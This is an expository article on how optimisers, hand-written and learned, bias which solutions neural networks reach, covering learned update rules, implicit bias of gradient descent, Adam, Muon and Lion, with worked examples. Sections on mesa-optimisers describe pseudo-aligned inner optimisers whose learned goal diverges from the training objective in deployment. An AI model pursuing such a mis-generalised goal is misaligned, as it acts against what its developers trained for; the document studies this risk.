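# Biases of learned optimisers: designed or emergent, and whether they persist

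## What is a learned optimiser, and what counts as a bias of one?

In machine learning, an optimiser is a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers, also called weights) to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. People write most optimisers by hand. The simplest, gradient descent, computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Adam, the usual choice for large language models, also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter separately. A learned optimiser is an optimisation procedure produced by training.

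The term "learned optimiser" refers to two different things. A learned update rule is a parametrised function, often a small neural network, that replaces the hand-written update formula and trains other models. An inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is an optimisation procedure that a network learned to run internally while being trained for another task. In both cases, nobody specified how the optimiser should behave in every situation, so its biases may come from the people who set up the training or from the training itself. Whether those biases persist is an open question.

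### Update rules that come out of training

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the usual step, learning rate times gradient, with the output of a small recurrent network, meaning a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, write the general form as

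φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − f(zₜ; θ)

Here φ stands for the parameters of the model being trained and θ for the parameters of the update rule f. The input zₜ contains statistics available at step t, such as gradients, loss values, current parameters and the step number. If f is a constant times the gradient, the formula is ordinary gradient descent.

Something has to set θ, and that is the work of meta-training. It picks a practice task, starts a fresh model on it, runs the rule for T steps and adds up the losses along the way:

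L(θ; T) = Σ cₜ ℓₜ(φₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T

where ℓₜ is the model's loss at step t and cₜ is the weight given to that step. Meta-training then changes θ to make this meta-loss smaller, and repeats the whole business over many runs. T is the horizon.

The choice of weights cₜ matters. If only the last one is above zero, only the final loss counts, which is arguably what a user wants. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this gives training too little information, because only the last step contributes a signal, so they weighted all steps equally. Equal weights reward fast progress early on, when losses are large. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained a rule on the average loss for linear regression problems. The rule beat a well-tuned hand-written optimiser on that average, although the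 hand-written one was still lowering the loss late in the run.

In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) build on a design whose update rule has 197 parameters. The same small network runs once for every parameter of the model being trained, taking 39 numbers about that parameter as input. They meta-trained their version for 4.5 GPU hours on four tasks that involved classifying 8-by-8-pixel images. Differentiating through a long training run gives very noisy gradients, so they instead changed θ slightly at random and compared the resulting losses, updating θ after every 50 inner steps. They then fixed θ and used the rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than the ones used for meta-training. The user still sets the step size by hand.

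### Optimisers inside a network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimiser". "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", below rather than above. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in a bottle, because it was the human designer who searched for a good shape. The training algorithm that produces a network is the base optimiser, and the objective that the network's own search uses to score candidates is the mesa-objective.

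An inner optimiser can be simple. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) hypothesises that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn to use gradient information to fit a small temporary model to the text in front of them, and then predict the next token from that model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as one possible account of in-context learning, the ability to adapt to examples in the input without changing the weights. On that account, base training supplies both the algorithm for in-context learning and its objective.

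| Level | Learned update rule | Inner optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| What people set | The rule's inputs and structure, the practice tasks, the meta-loss | The architecture, the training data, the loss, the base optimiser |
| Outer training | Meta-training, which adjusts θ | Base training, which adjusts the network's weights |
| The optimiser | The function f with its trained θ | A procedure within the network's computation |
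| What it optimises | The parameters φ of another model | Plans, outputs or a temporary model of the current input |

A learned update rule could serve as the base optimiser for a network in which an inner optimiser develops, and a bias of the rule might affect which inner optimiser arises.

### One equation, two answers

Suppose a model has two weights and one training example, which it fits exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Both weights start at zero, and the loss is the squared loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)².

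The gradient of that loss is the current error multiplied by (1, 2). Gradient descent therefore always moves the second weight twice as far as the first, and the only point on that path that satisfies the equation is (1, 2). Sign descent, a common simplified stand-in for Adam, ignores the size of each entry in the gradient and keeps only its sign. The two signs agree here, so both weights move by equal amounts and end at (5/3, 5/3). (The steps have to shrink towards zero, though slowly enough that their sum has no limit. With a fixed step the weights would usually hop back and forth across the answer.)

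Both models fit the data perfectly. On a new input of (1, 0), one outputs 1 and the other about 1.67. The data, model, loss and starting point were the same, so the difference comes from the optimiser alone.

An inductive bias is a tendency to end at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture or from a penalty on large weights added to the loss. An implicit bias is an inductive bias that comes from the optimisation procedure and not from any explicit penalty, as in the example. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that if gradient descent reaches an exact fit on a linear problem like this one, it reaches the fit closest to its start in straight-line distance. For sign descent from zero with a single training input, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove in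 *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that the limit is the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the example, that weight is 5/3, compared with 2 for gradient descent.

*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that gradient descent and sign descent both take the steepest step available under some measure of length. Gradient descent uses straight-line distance, and sign descent uses the largest single coordinate. However, methods of this kind do not always find the smallest solution by their own measure. Gunasekar and colleagues tried steepest descent under another measure, the 4/3-norm, and found that the end point depended on the step size. Even with infinitely small steps, the method missed the smallest solution. Knowing an optimiser's formula is therefore not enough to know its bias, and for a learned update rule the formula is a trained network.

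Where gradient descent ends also depends on where it starts. If it starts from (1, 0) rather than (0, 0), it ends at (1.8, 1.6). Meta-training can therefore change a bias by training the starting point, without changing the update formula. MAML, for instance, looks for initial weights from which a few gradient steps are enough to learn a new task. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) presents evidence that part of the resulting inductive bias lies in the geometry of the states that the learner can reach from those weights.

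Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, extend the point to deep networks. The architecture limits which functions a model can represent, and the optimiser narrows these to the ones training can reach. They add that our choices impose biases "whether we are aware of them or not", so they want people to choose those biases deliberately.

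### Three meanings of "bias"

The gap between (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3) is a preference among solutions. "Preference" is shorthand here, since nothing in the formula wants anything.

Researchers also use "bias" for properties of the training dynamics, such as how large the steps are, whether they settle down and whether training diverges. Harrison and colleagues mainly mean this when they discuss improving a learned optimiser's inductive bias. In the one-equation example, the step size changes the dynamics but not the solution that a convergent run reaches. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error by 1 − 5η. At η = 0.1, the error halves at every step. At η = 0.5, it grows by half and changes sign at every step, so the run diverges. Every step size between 0 and 0.4 leads to the same solution, (1, 2). With many parameters, there is one such factor for each independent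 direction (an eigenvalue of the update). For the quadratic problems that Harrison and colleagues analyse, stability requires every factor to be smaller than one in absolute value.

A habit of the dynamics can sometimes cause a preference among solutions, though it takes a separate measurement to know whether it does. Gunasekar and colleagues also ran natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient by a local measure of distance, on a nearly identical problem, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Changing only the step size changed which exact fit it reached.

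A bias can also be a preference among goals, but only in an inner optimiser that has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, but they call for different behaviour if the agent is placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors. As with the weights in w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, training leaves several candidate goals, and a bias of the base optimiser or the architecture determines which one the network ends up with. That goal then steers the inner search.

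A learned update rule of the form above has no goal in this sense. It receives gradients from a loss that the user supplies, so changing the loss changes what the rule optimises. Many trained networks have no mesa-objective either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that any behaviour can be described as if it served some objective, even that of a bottle cap. A claim about a network's goal bias therefore needs evidence that the network carries out a search internally.

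### Designed, emergent, and some of each

A bias of a learned optimiser is designed if people built it into the optimiser's structure or deliberately trained for it, and emergent if it arose from training without anyone specifying it. The distinction concerns where a bias came from, so two optimisers can behave alike even though the bias is designed in one and emergent in the other.

Momentum can be designed into a learned optimiser or emerge through training. An optimiser with momentum keeps a velocity, hₖ₊₁ = βhₖ + gₖ, which is a fading sum of past gradients g, and moves along that instead of the latest gradient. *Celo2* supplies three such averages as hand-designed inputs to the learned rule, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. Andrychowicz and colleagues supplied only a memory, which they said would let the network combine past gradients in a way "similar to momentum". Maheswaranathan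 and colleagues likewise gave a recurrent network only the current gradient, and it learned during training to use its memory to implement momentum.

The momentum in that last example is probably partly designed and partly emergent. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe any optimiser of this type by a function that updates its internal state and a readout that turns the state into a step. People specify both in full when they write an optimiser by hand, but for a learned optimiser they specify only the form, and meta-training sets the parameters. The designers therefore chose to give this optimiser the capacity to remember, while training led it to use that capacity as momentum and set the rate at which old gradients fade. It helps to state a bias as narrowly as possible before asking whether it was designed or emergent. Even then, the case is mixed if a designer picks a recurrent network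 in the hope of getting momentum.

People can also design a bias without writing it into the rule. During meta-training, Moudgil and colleagues multiply the starting weights of the practice tasks by random factors, which in this technique typically range from 0.001 to 1,000, to push the rule towards working at any scale. The resulting bias counts as designed under the definition above, since they aimed the training at it. Inner optimisers are closer to the emergent end. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* describes their learning rules as a by-product of base training, which is the only part under explicit control.

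### What it would mean for a bias to last

"Persistence" is ambiguous in a similar way. In one sense, it concerns whether a bias lasts when people keep training the optimiser. An update rule may get more meta-training, perhaps on new tasks; Moudgil and colleagues suggest doing this with language modelling but leave it for later. For an inner optimiser, continued base training changes the weights that implement it. Both kinds of training change θ, or its counterpart in the network, and can therefore change the bias.

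In another sense, a bias persists if it remains when people freeze the optimiser and use it on new tasks. The inputs may then be unlike anything in training, and a trained function can behave unexpectedly on them. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a rule on a network with one layer of 20 sigmoid units. Frozen, it still beat hand-written optimisers on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers, but it failed when they replaced the sigmoid with ReLU, a different activation function. Results like these measure loss, however, and a frozen rule could still reach a low loss on a new task while its preference among solutions changes, or keep that preference while its loss gets worse.

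With inner optimisers, the worry can instead be that a bias persists too well. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not robustly on future data, whether in testing, deployment or further training. The agent that learned to seek red things is a problem when the doors are blue because its goal stayed the same.

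The remaining sense concerns traces that the optimiser leaves in the trained model after it is no longer used. Suppose the two earlier solutions are both trained further, by gradient descent, on a new example that requires only w₁ = 2. The model at (1, 2) moves to (2, 2), and the model at (5/3, 5/3) moves to (2, 5/3). The second weight still shows which optimiser came first, because training on the new example doesn't change it. If the new data had determined both weights, this difference would have disappeared.

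A similar effect occurs in real networks. Qu and colleagues trained two language models of 561 million parameters from scratch, one with Adam and one with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. They then trained each model further on a new text collection, once with each optimiser. Both models did better when the second optimiser matched the first, by roughly one to three per cent in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Adam and Muon are both hand-written, and Qu and colleagues hypothesise that the effect is linked to the optimisers' implicit biases.

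## Are the biases of hand-written optimisers designed?

People wrote Adam and Muon, but they did not design all of the optimisers' biases. An update formula specifies a single step. Where thousands of steps lead is a separate mathematical question, which researchers have often answered only after the optimiser was in wide use. Biases that nobody planned in a hand-written optimiser are better described as "unintended" than "emergent", because there is no meta-training for them to emerge from. They follow from a formula that someone wrote for another reason, such as speed or numerical stability.

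### Gradient descent and the widest margin

The best-understood case is a linear classifier with two classes. The model computes w·x, the weighted sum of the inputs, and its sign gives the class. If we flip the sign of every input in the negative class, the model gets example n right when w·xₙ is above zero. The data are separable if some w gets every example right. Training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)) with u = w·xₙ, summed over the examples.

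On separable data, this loss has no minimum at any finite w. Once w classifies everything correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further without changing any prediction. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction affects the predictions. Usually many directions separate the data, and the loss approaches zero along all of them.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the direction of the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, which equals the smallest w·xₙ divided by the length of the weight vector w.

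1. Take any w* that separates the data. Its product with the gradient is a sum of negative terms, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. Gradient descent with a small enough step size nevertheless drives the gradient towards zero, which can only happen if w grows without limit and every w·xₙ grows with it.
2. For large u, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−u). Example n therefore contributes to each update in proportion to e^(−w·xₙ).
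3. Suppose the direction of w settles down. As w gets longer, the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, come to dominate the update. If w·x is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first counts e¹⁰ times as much, or about 22,000 times.
4. From then on, each step adds a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. The growth swamps the starting point, so w itself ends up pointing along such a combination. This is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

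The full proof must also show that the direction converges, which it does very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the best margin shrinks only like 1/log t, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly halves the gap.

A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, computes the same separator because its designers wrote the margin into its objective. Gradient descent finds it even though neither the loss nor the update formula contains the margin. The bias also depends on the loss and on how the inputs are encoded. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a large family of losses whose tails fall faster than any polynomial, and fails for heavier tails. Programmers often give a classifier an adjustable offset by adding a constant input of 1. Soudry and colleagues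 point out that gradient descent then maximises the margin in the enlarged space, which is a different problem from maximising it in the original one.

### Adam's bias depends on its settings

Adam changes the weights by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, with decay rates β₁ and β₂. The small constant ε, 10⁻⁸ by default, is there for numerical stability.

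Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that with ε = 0 and a decaying learning rate, Adam converges to a different separator from gradient descent. Adam's separator maximises the max-norm margin, which divides by the size of the largest single weight instead of the straight-line length of w. With the training input from the earlier one-equation example, gradient descent's separator points along (1, 2) and Adam's along (1, 1). For a new input of (3, −2), gradient descent's separator gives −1 and Adam's gives +1, so they put the input in different classes.

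Wang and co-authors had earlier concluded the opposite, that Adam ends at the same separator as gradient descent. Both results are correct. Wang and co-authors kept ε positive, and if training goes on forever, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε. Adam's denominator is then nearly constant, so Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum.

Real training runs are finite, so it matters how long each phase lasts. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) derives this for small positive ε and step sizes that shrink like t^(−a), with a between 1/3 and 1. The updates become gradient-like after on the order of (log 1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) steps, when the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Reaching a Euclidean margin better than any max-norm solution offers takes on the order of (1/ε)^(c/(1−a)) steps, where c stays between positive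 constants that the paper does not determine. With a = 1/2 and the default ε of 10^(−8), the first expression is about 340 and the second is (10^8)^(2c), ignoring constant factors. By the time the updates become gradient-like, w is already long, so the small steps that follow take a very long time to turn it.

For deep networks, the learning-rate schedule also matters. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study networks in which multiplying all weights by z multiplies the output by z^L, such as an L-layer ReLU network without offset terms. They set ε to zero, let the learning rate follow t^α, and assume that the network eventually fits the data and its loss goes to zero.

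| Schedule | With three layers | What Adam tends to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| α below 1/L − 1 | Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | The max-norm margin |
| α from 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | Between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | The max-norm margin, if the gradient settles in a direction with no zero entries |
| α above 1/L − 1/2 | Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | A weighted Euclidean margin, with weights that depend on the run |

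The last row includes a constant learning rate for any network with more than two layers. In this row, new squared gradients shrink faster than old ones decay in v, so the early gradients keep determining how Adam scales each weight's updates relative to the others. Adam becomes momentum gradient descent with a fixed scale for each weight, and different starting weights can lead to different solutions. For linear networks with one unit per layer, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single measure of size, other than a constant, describes what Adam minimises across all runs. For wider linear networks, they rule out every convex measure, including all squared norms.

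They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to tell odd from even digits, using 1,024 images from MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and five random seeds. With ε = 0, the steepest schedule gave the largest max-norm margin, and the flattest ones gave small, shrinking margins. With the default ε and the steeper schedules, the max-norm margin eventually fell while the Euclidean margin rose, but the ordering of the schedules lasted until the end of training. The theory describes full-batch training in continuous time, at losses far below where most people stop training, so it is better evidence about what Adam's formula implies than about any particular language model.

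Batch size can change the bias too. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the Euclidean separator if it sees one example per step, whereas Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size. Cattaneo and Shigida's *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) predicts that raising β₂ pushes large-batch training towards sharper regions, where the loss rises more steeply when the weights move a little, and small-batch training towards flatter ones. Kingma and Ba wrote Adam's update rule by hand, but Cattaneo and Shigida trace the usual values of β₁ and β₂, 0.9 and 0.999, to a grid search that Kingma and Ba ran.

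### What Muon's equal steps give up

One of Muon's properties was designed: it is meant to even out each update by setting all the non-zero strengths (singular values) to one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studied how this affects simplicity bias, the tendency to learn a simple solution first and add complexity gradually.

For two-layer linear networks that start from small weights, the theory gives a clear contrast. Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, and needs time proportional to 1/s to get started on a pattern of strength s. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum, learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes one of strength s in time proportional to √s. For a pattern a quarter as strong, the first time is four times as long and the second is half as long. (Random sampling of weights can help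 show how much of a simplicity bias needs gradient descent at all.)

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also indicated the label. To see which cue each network used, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches, mostly classified images by the digit. The network trained with Muon relied more on the pixel.

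Whether Muon favours spurious features depends on the data. On digits without the pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy when the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did when it had been bright. SGD concentrates on the dominant cue, which helps if that cue is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel.

Another experiment used seven input sources and seven output domains, joined by a shared layer. The task was to map four numbers to four vectors, with each source encoding the numbers differently. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these perfectly, but only SGD produced the right function on the unseen pairings. Its shared layer ended up close to rank 4, the dimension of the underlying task, while spectral gradient descent memorised the training pairings. All the layers were linear, and spectral gradient descent is a simplified version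 of Muon. For full Muon, the paper reports that a two-layer transformer similarly failed to extrapolate to unseen but related data, while its SGD-trained counterpart succeeded. Because the main comparison throughout is with SGD, these results are less informative about replacing Adam with Muon in a large language model.

The equal steps are a designed bias of the dynamics. On some data, those steps lead to a preference for solutions that memorise the pairings or rely on the pixel, and it seems unlikely that anyone designed that preference.

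### Similar errors, different forecasts

An unintended bias can go unnoticed if people compare optimisers only by their test error. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for S&P 500 stocks. They paired each of four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for each combination, and repeated every fit 13 times. The test set had 564,795 observations.

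In 59 of the 66 comparisons between combinations, the average errors were not statistically distinguishable. This doesn't show that they were equal, since noise can hide a difference. In an equivalence test, 31 pairs had average errors within 0.005 of each other, where typical errors were between 0.57 and 0.59.

To check whether the predictions also agreed, Cortesi and colleagues refitted the models from shared starting weights with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from two different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than predictions from repeated runs of either one. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on the transformer. Predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%.

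The models also used the past differently. Among LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, those trained with Adam concentrated on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave noticeable weight to a band of days further back. When the forecasts were used to rank stocks for a portfolio, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% at similar risk-adjusted returns. Each optimiser had its own tuned settings, so the differences may not come from the update formulas alone. The study does show that two optimisers with similar results on the usual score can still lead to different decisions.

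### Lion, a formula that came out of a search

Lion sits between hand-written optimisers and learned ones. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes how a search over programs found it. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey, the method combined evolutionary search from a warm start with restarts, pruning, staged selection and simplification of the winning program. The result is short enough to write on one line:

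wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η (sign(m) + λwₜ)

Here m blends a running average of past gradients with the latest one, and λ sets the weight decay. Lion saves memory by not keeping Adam's average of squared gradients. Apart from the decay, it moves every weight by the same amount. Its discoverers report that it matches or outperforms Adam on language modelling, and Google uses it in production for search advertising.

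Once Lion's formula was known, people could analyse it like any other. The sign term is never larger than one in size, so if a weight exceeds 1/λ in size, the decay term λw outweighs it and the weight shrinks, whatever the gradient. With λ = 0.1, no weight can stay above 10 or below −10. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves that Lion converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight within these limits. At such a point, any weight whose gradient is not zero sits at one of the limits. Zhang and colleagues credit Chen and co-authors with a similar result from 2023 for a continuous-time version. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) studies a wider family, Lion-K, using a quantity that the dynamics minimise even though the loss may rise along the way.

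The box needs only weight decay and steps of limited size, which people had already combined by hand, so the search did not discover constrained optimisation. AdamW, a hand-written version of Adam with weight decay, has both ingredients, at least roughly. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW converges, with ε ignored, it too ends at a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for a max-norm constraint. The search contributed the choice to keep only the sign and discard the squared gradients.

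Even that choice depended on the search space, the set of programs that the search could build. A search can find a sign update only if the space contains one, and a warm start favours some programs over others. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a separate evolutionary search that also reached sign-based updates, and treats this as convergent evidence that they work well. However, this search came after Lion, and its designers also had to make sign updates available. The optimiser it found kept Adam-style terms that Lion lacks, so the two optimisers share the sign update but differ in much of the rest.

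The scoring also affects what a search finds. The second search settled on β₁ = 0.855 and β₂ = 0.936, which makes the optimiser respond faster to recent gradients than Adam does. The paper suggests that this may suit the 500-step runs used for scoring but not longer ones. Separating the effects of the score and the search space would require repeating a search in the same space with a different score, and then with the same score in a space without the sign function. Nobody had to specify Lion's bias towards a box. On the existing evidence, the form of that bias owes a lot to the search space, and its selection to the score.

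### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues want people to choose such biases deliberately, and they use forgetting as an example. Adam scales each weight's update separately, while Shampoo, an optimiser normally used to speed up training, also takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. The researchers reasoned that this should avoid wasted movement and produce more compact internal representations, and so disturb earlier learning less.

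Pascanu and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Shampoo gave better average accuracy over the three tasks than SGD or AdamW, and the networks it trained had lower-dimensional representations. In a second test, where classes arrived two at a time, networks trained with Adam forgot much more sharply than those trained with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. The researchers describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Still, if someone picks Shampoo to reduce forgetting, its bias is designed under the definition used here, even though others use the same formula for speed.

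The volatility study gives mixed support to the objection that architecture and data matter more than an optimiser's bias. Good inputs mattered more than the choice of optimiser in that study, since the lowest error, 0.5671, came from a linear model with hand-chosen averages of past volatility over several time spans, and no combination of network and optimiser matched it. Architecture did not show the same advantage. Under Adam, replacing a plain feed-forward network with a convolutional one changed the average error by 0.0005, whereas replacing Adam with SGD changed it by 0.0029 in the feed-forward network and 0.0158 in the convolutional one (the SGD runs varied a lot, so neither figure is precise). But architecture did affect how much the choice of optimiser changed the predictions, and the transformer showed the least separation between Adam and Muon.

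Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, compared many of these factors by matching runs at the same training loss and measuring which parts of the network received the updates. The learning rate's effect mostly disappeared after matching. Data statistics, network width, activation function, batch size and the strength of Adam-style rescaling each left a distinct pattern. These results support the view that bias has several sources, but do not rank them.

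A general ranking may not exist, because the factors interact. Network depth determines which schedules give Adam a max-norm bias, and the brightness of one pixel determines whether SGD or Muon handles a misleading cue better. The proposal of Pascanu and colleagues could still work, but it would be harder than picking an optimiser from a list of known biases. Anyone who chooses Shampoo to reduce forgetting, or SGD for simplicity, would need to measure that property on their own architecture and data.

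## Which biases do designers build into learned update rules?

Before meta-training starts, designers choose what information a learned update rule receives, how it turns that information into a step, which parts of the step stay fixed, which tasks it is trained on and how to score the result. Any of these choices can build in a bias.

### Inputs and structure

*Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the 197-parameter design behind Celo2. The rule receives the parameter's value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients and estimates of the gradient's typical size, so it can easily express something like momentum or Adam. Metz and colleagues chose to include the running averages but left their timescales to meta-training.

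Some inputs encode the step number t. *PyLO* (2025), which describes a PyTorch implementation of learned optimisers, lists eleven of these for the same rule. Each has the form tanh(t/x), with x between 1 and 100,000, and levels off near 1 once t is well above x. These inputs let the rule behave differently late in a run, for instance by taking smaller steps. They can also take values that never came up in meta-training. With x = 100,000, the input reaches only 0.02 in a 2,000-step practice run, but 0.76 after 100,000 steps.

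*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) supplies the update rule with past gradients in slots. Six slots cover 63 steps during meta-training, and on a new task the slots cover the whole run. The designers therefore choose how far back the information goes, while meta-training determines how the rule combines it.

The structure of a rule also limits what meta-training can find. The 2022 design handles each parameter separately, so two parameters with identical inputs get identical updates. This lets the rule train models of any size, but makes it hard to express an update like Muon's, which depends on a whole weight matrix. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, found signs of this limit when they made rules imitate a hand-written optimiser early in meta-training. Imitating Adam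 worked best for the parameter-by-parameter rule, while imitating Muon worked best for Celo2, which includes a matrix operation. They suggest that each rule did better with an optimiser whose updates its structure could express.

A hyperparameter controller is much more restricted. Metz and colleagues built one in which a recurrent network outputs only Adam's learning rate, β₁, β₂ and ε for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix). Every update is therefore still an Adam update, whatever the network learns in meta-training.

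### A fixed descent term

In 2022, Harrison and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a hand-written descent term to the free output of a network. They first studied the effect on a quadratic loss, where the mathematics is tractable. Let H be the matrix of curvatures, which gives the gradient Hφ if the minimum is at zero and there is no noise. The update is

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − (αI + P)Hφₜ = Aφₜ, with A = I − (αI + P)H

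Here I is the identity matrix, α is the strength of the fixed descent term, and P is a matrix learned during meta-training. As before, training diverges if any eigenvalue of A is larger than one in absolute value.

Their Theorem 1 takes α ≥ 0 and positive curvature in every direction. It gives two conditions that together keep every eigenvalue of A at or below one in absolute value:

−α ≤ λmin(P)

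λmax(P) ≤ 2/λmax(H) − α

where λmin and λmax are a matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues. The lower limit on P allows the learned term to point uphill, as long as the descent term is strong enough to outweigh it. The upper limit prevents steps that overshoot the minimum by more than the original error. Raising α relaxes the lower limit but tightens the upper one. (The paper states the theorem for any diagonalisable P with real eigenvalues, but the proof also needs P to be symmetric, as it usually is for matrices that rescale gradients.)

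Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in the other, so H = diag(10, 1), and meta-training has so far produced P = diag(−0.05, 0.1). The learned term goes uphill in the steep direction.

| α | Eigenvalues of A | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 0.9 | Diverges, because the steps go uphill |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.8 | Converges |
| 0.2 | −0.5 and 0.7 | Converges, although the theorem does not guarantee it |
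| 0.3 | −1.5 and 0.6 | Diverges, because the steps overshoot |

The theorem guarantees stability for α from 0.05 to 0.1, but training converges for any α between 0.05 and 0.25. The guaranteed range is narrower because the theorem pairs the largest eigenvalue of P with the largest curvature, and in this example they belong to different directions.

Stability also makes meta-training easier. The loss after t steps is a polynomial in A of degree 2t, so if an eigenvalue is above one, both the loss and its gradient grow very quickly as the run gets longer. An eigenvalue of 1.5 multiplies an error by about 640 million in 50 steps. Harrison and colleagues tested this on a noisy two-dimensional quadratic with 50-step runs. Meta-training came close to the optimum in under 1,000 iterations with a well-chosen α, but could take 100 times as long or fail with a badly chosen one.

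### How meta-training can cancel the term

A fixed α is unlikely to suit a whole run, since people usually lower the learning rate as training goes on. If P* is the best matrix to multiply the gradient by, meta-training can reach it by learning P = P* − αI. Then

αI + P = αI + P* − αI = P*

and the designed term has no effect. The code still contains the descent term, but the optimiser behaves as if nobody had added it.

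Harrison and colleagues argue that this kind of cancellation is fragile, because meta-training never gets P exactly right. For example, if α is 0.15, the curvature is 10, and the best net step is 0.01 times the gradient, then the learned term has to contribute −0.14. If it is 10% too weak, the net step becomes 0.024, more than twice what it should be. If it is 10% too strong, the net step becomes −0.004, which goes uphill, and training diverges because the eigenvalue is 1.04. Without a descent term, the same 10% errors would give harmless steps of 0.009 and 0.011.

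The argument assumes that errors grow in proportion to the learned term. If meta-training instead produced an error of fixed size, the net step would be off by that amount with or without a descent term. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that an additive error may not have the same effect, but consider their proportional model reasonable. To solve the problem, they let the network control the strength of the descent term directly, so that the network would not need to cancel that term.

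### The parts of STAR

They called the resulting optimiser STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". It modifies the 2022 rule of Metz and colleagues, and its update has two parts:

step = β₁ exp(β₂ m₁) g + β₃ (d/v) exp(β₄ m₂)

The network outputs d, m₁ and m₂, and the four β values are constants that Harrison and colleagues set to 0.001.

- **The descent direction g** combines Adam with AggMo, a hand-written method that uses momentum at several timescales. It does not pass through the network, so the update has a downhill component even before any meta-training.
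- **The magnitude controller, exp(β₂ m₁),** scales the descent term and needs only five extra weights. An exponential is always positive, so the controller can shrink the term but cannot reverse it.
- **The black-box part** contains the direction d, which the network is free to choose. Dividing it by v, a running estimate of gradient size, makes the step depend less on the curvature of the task.
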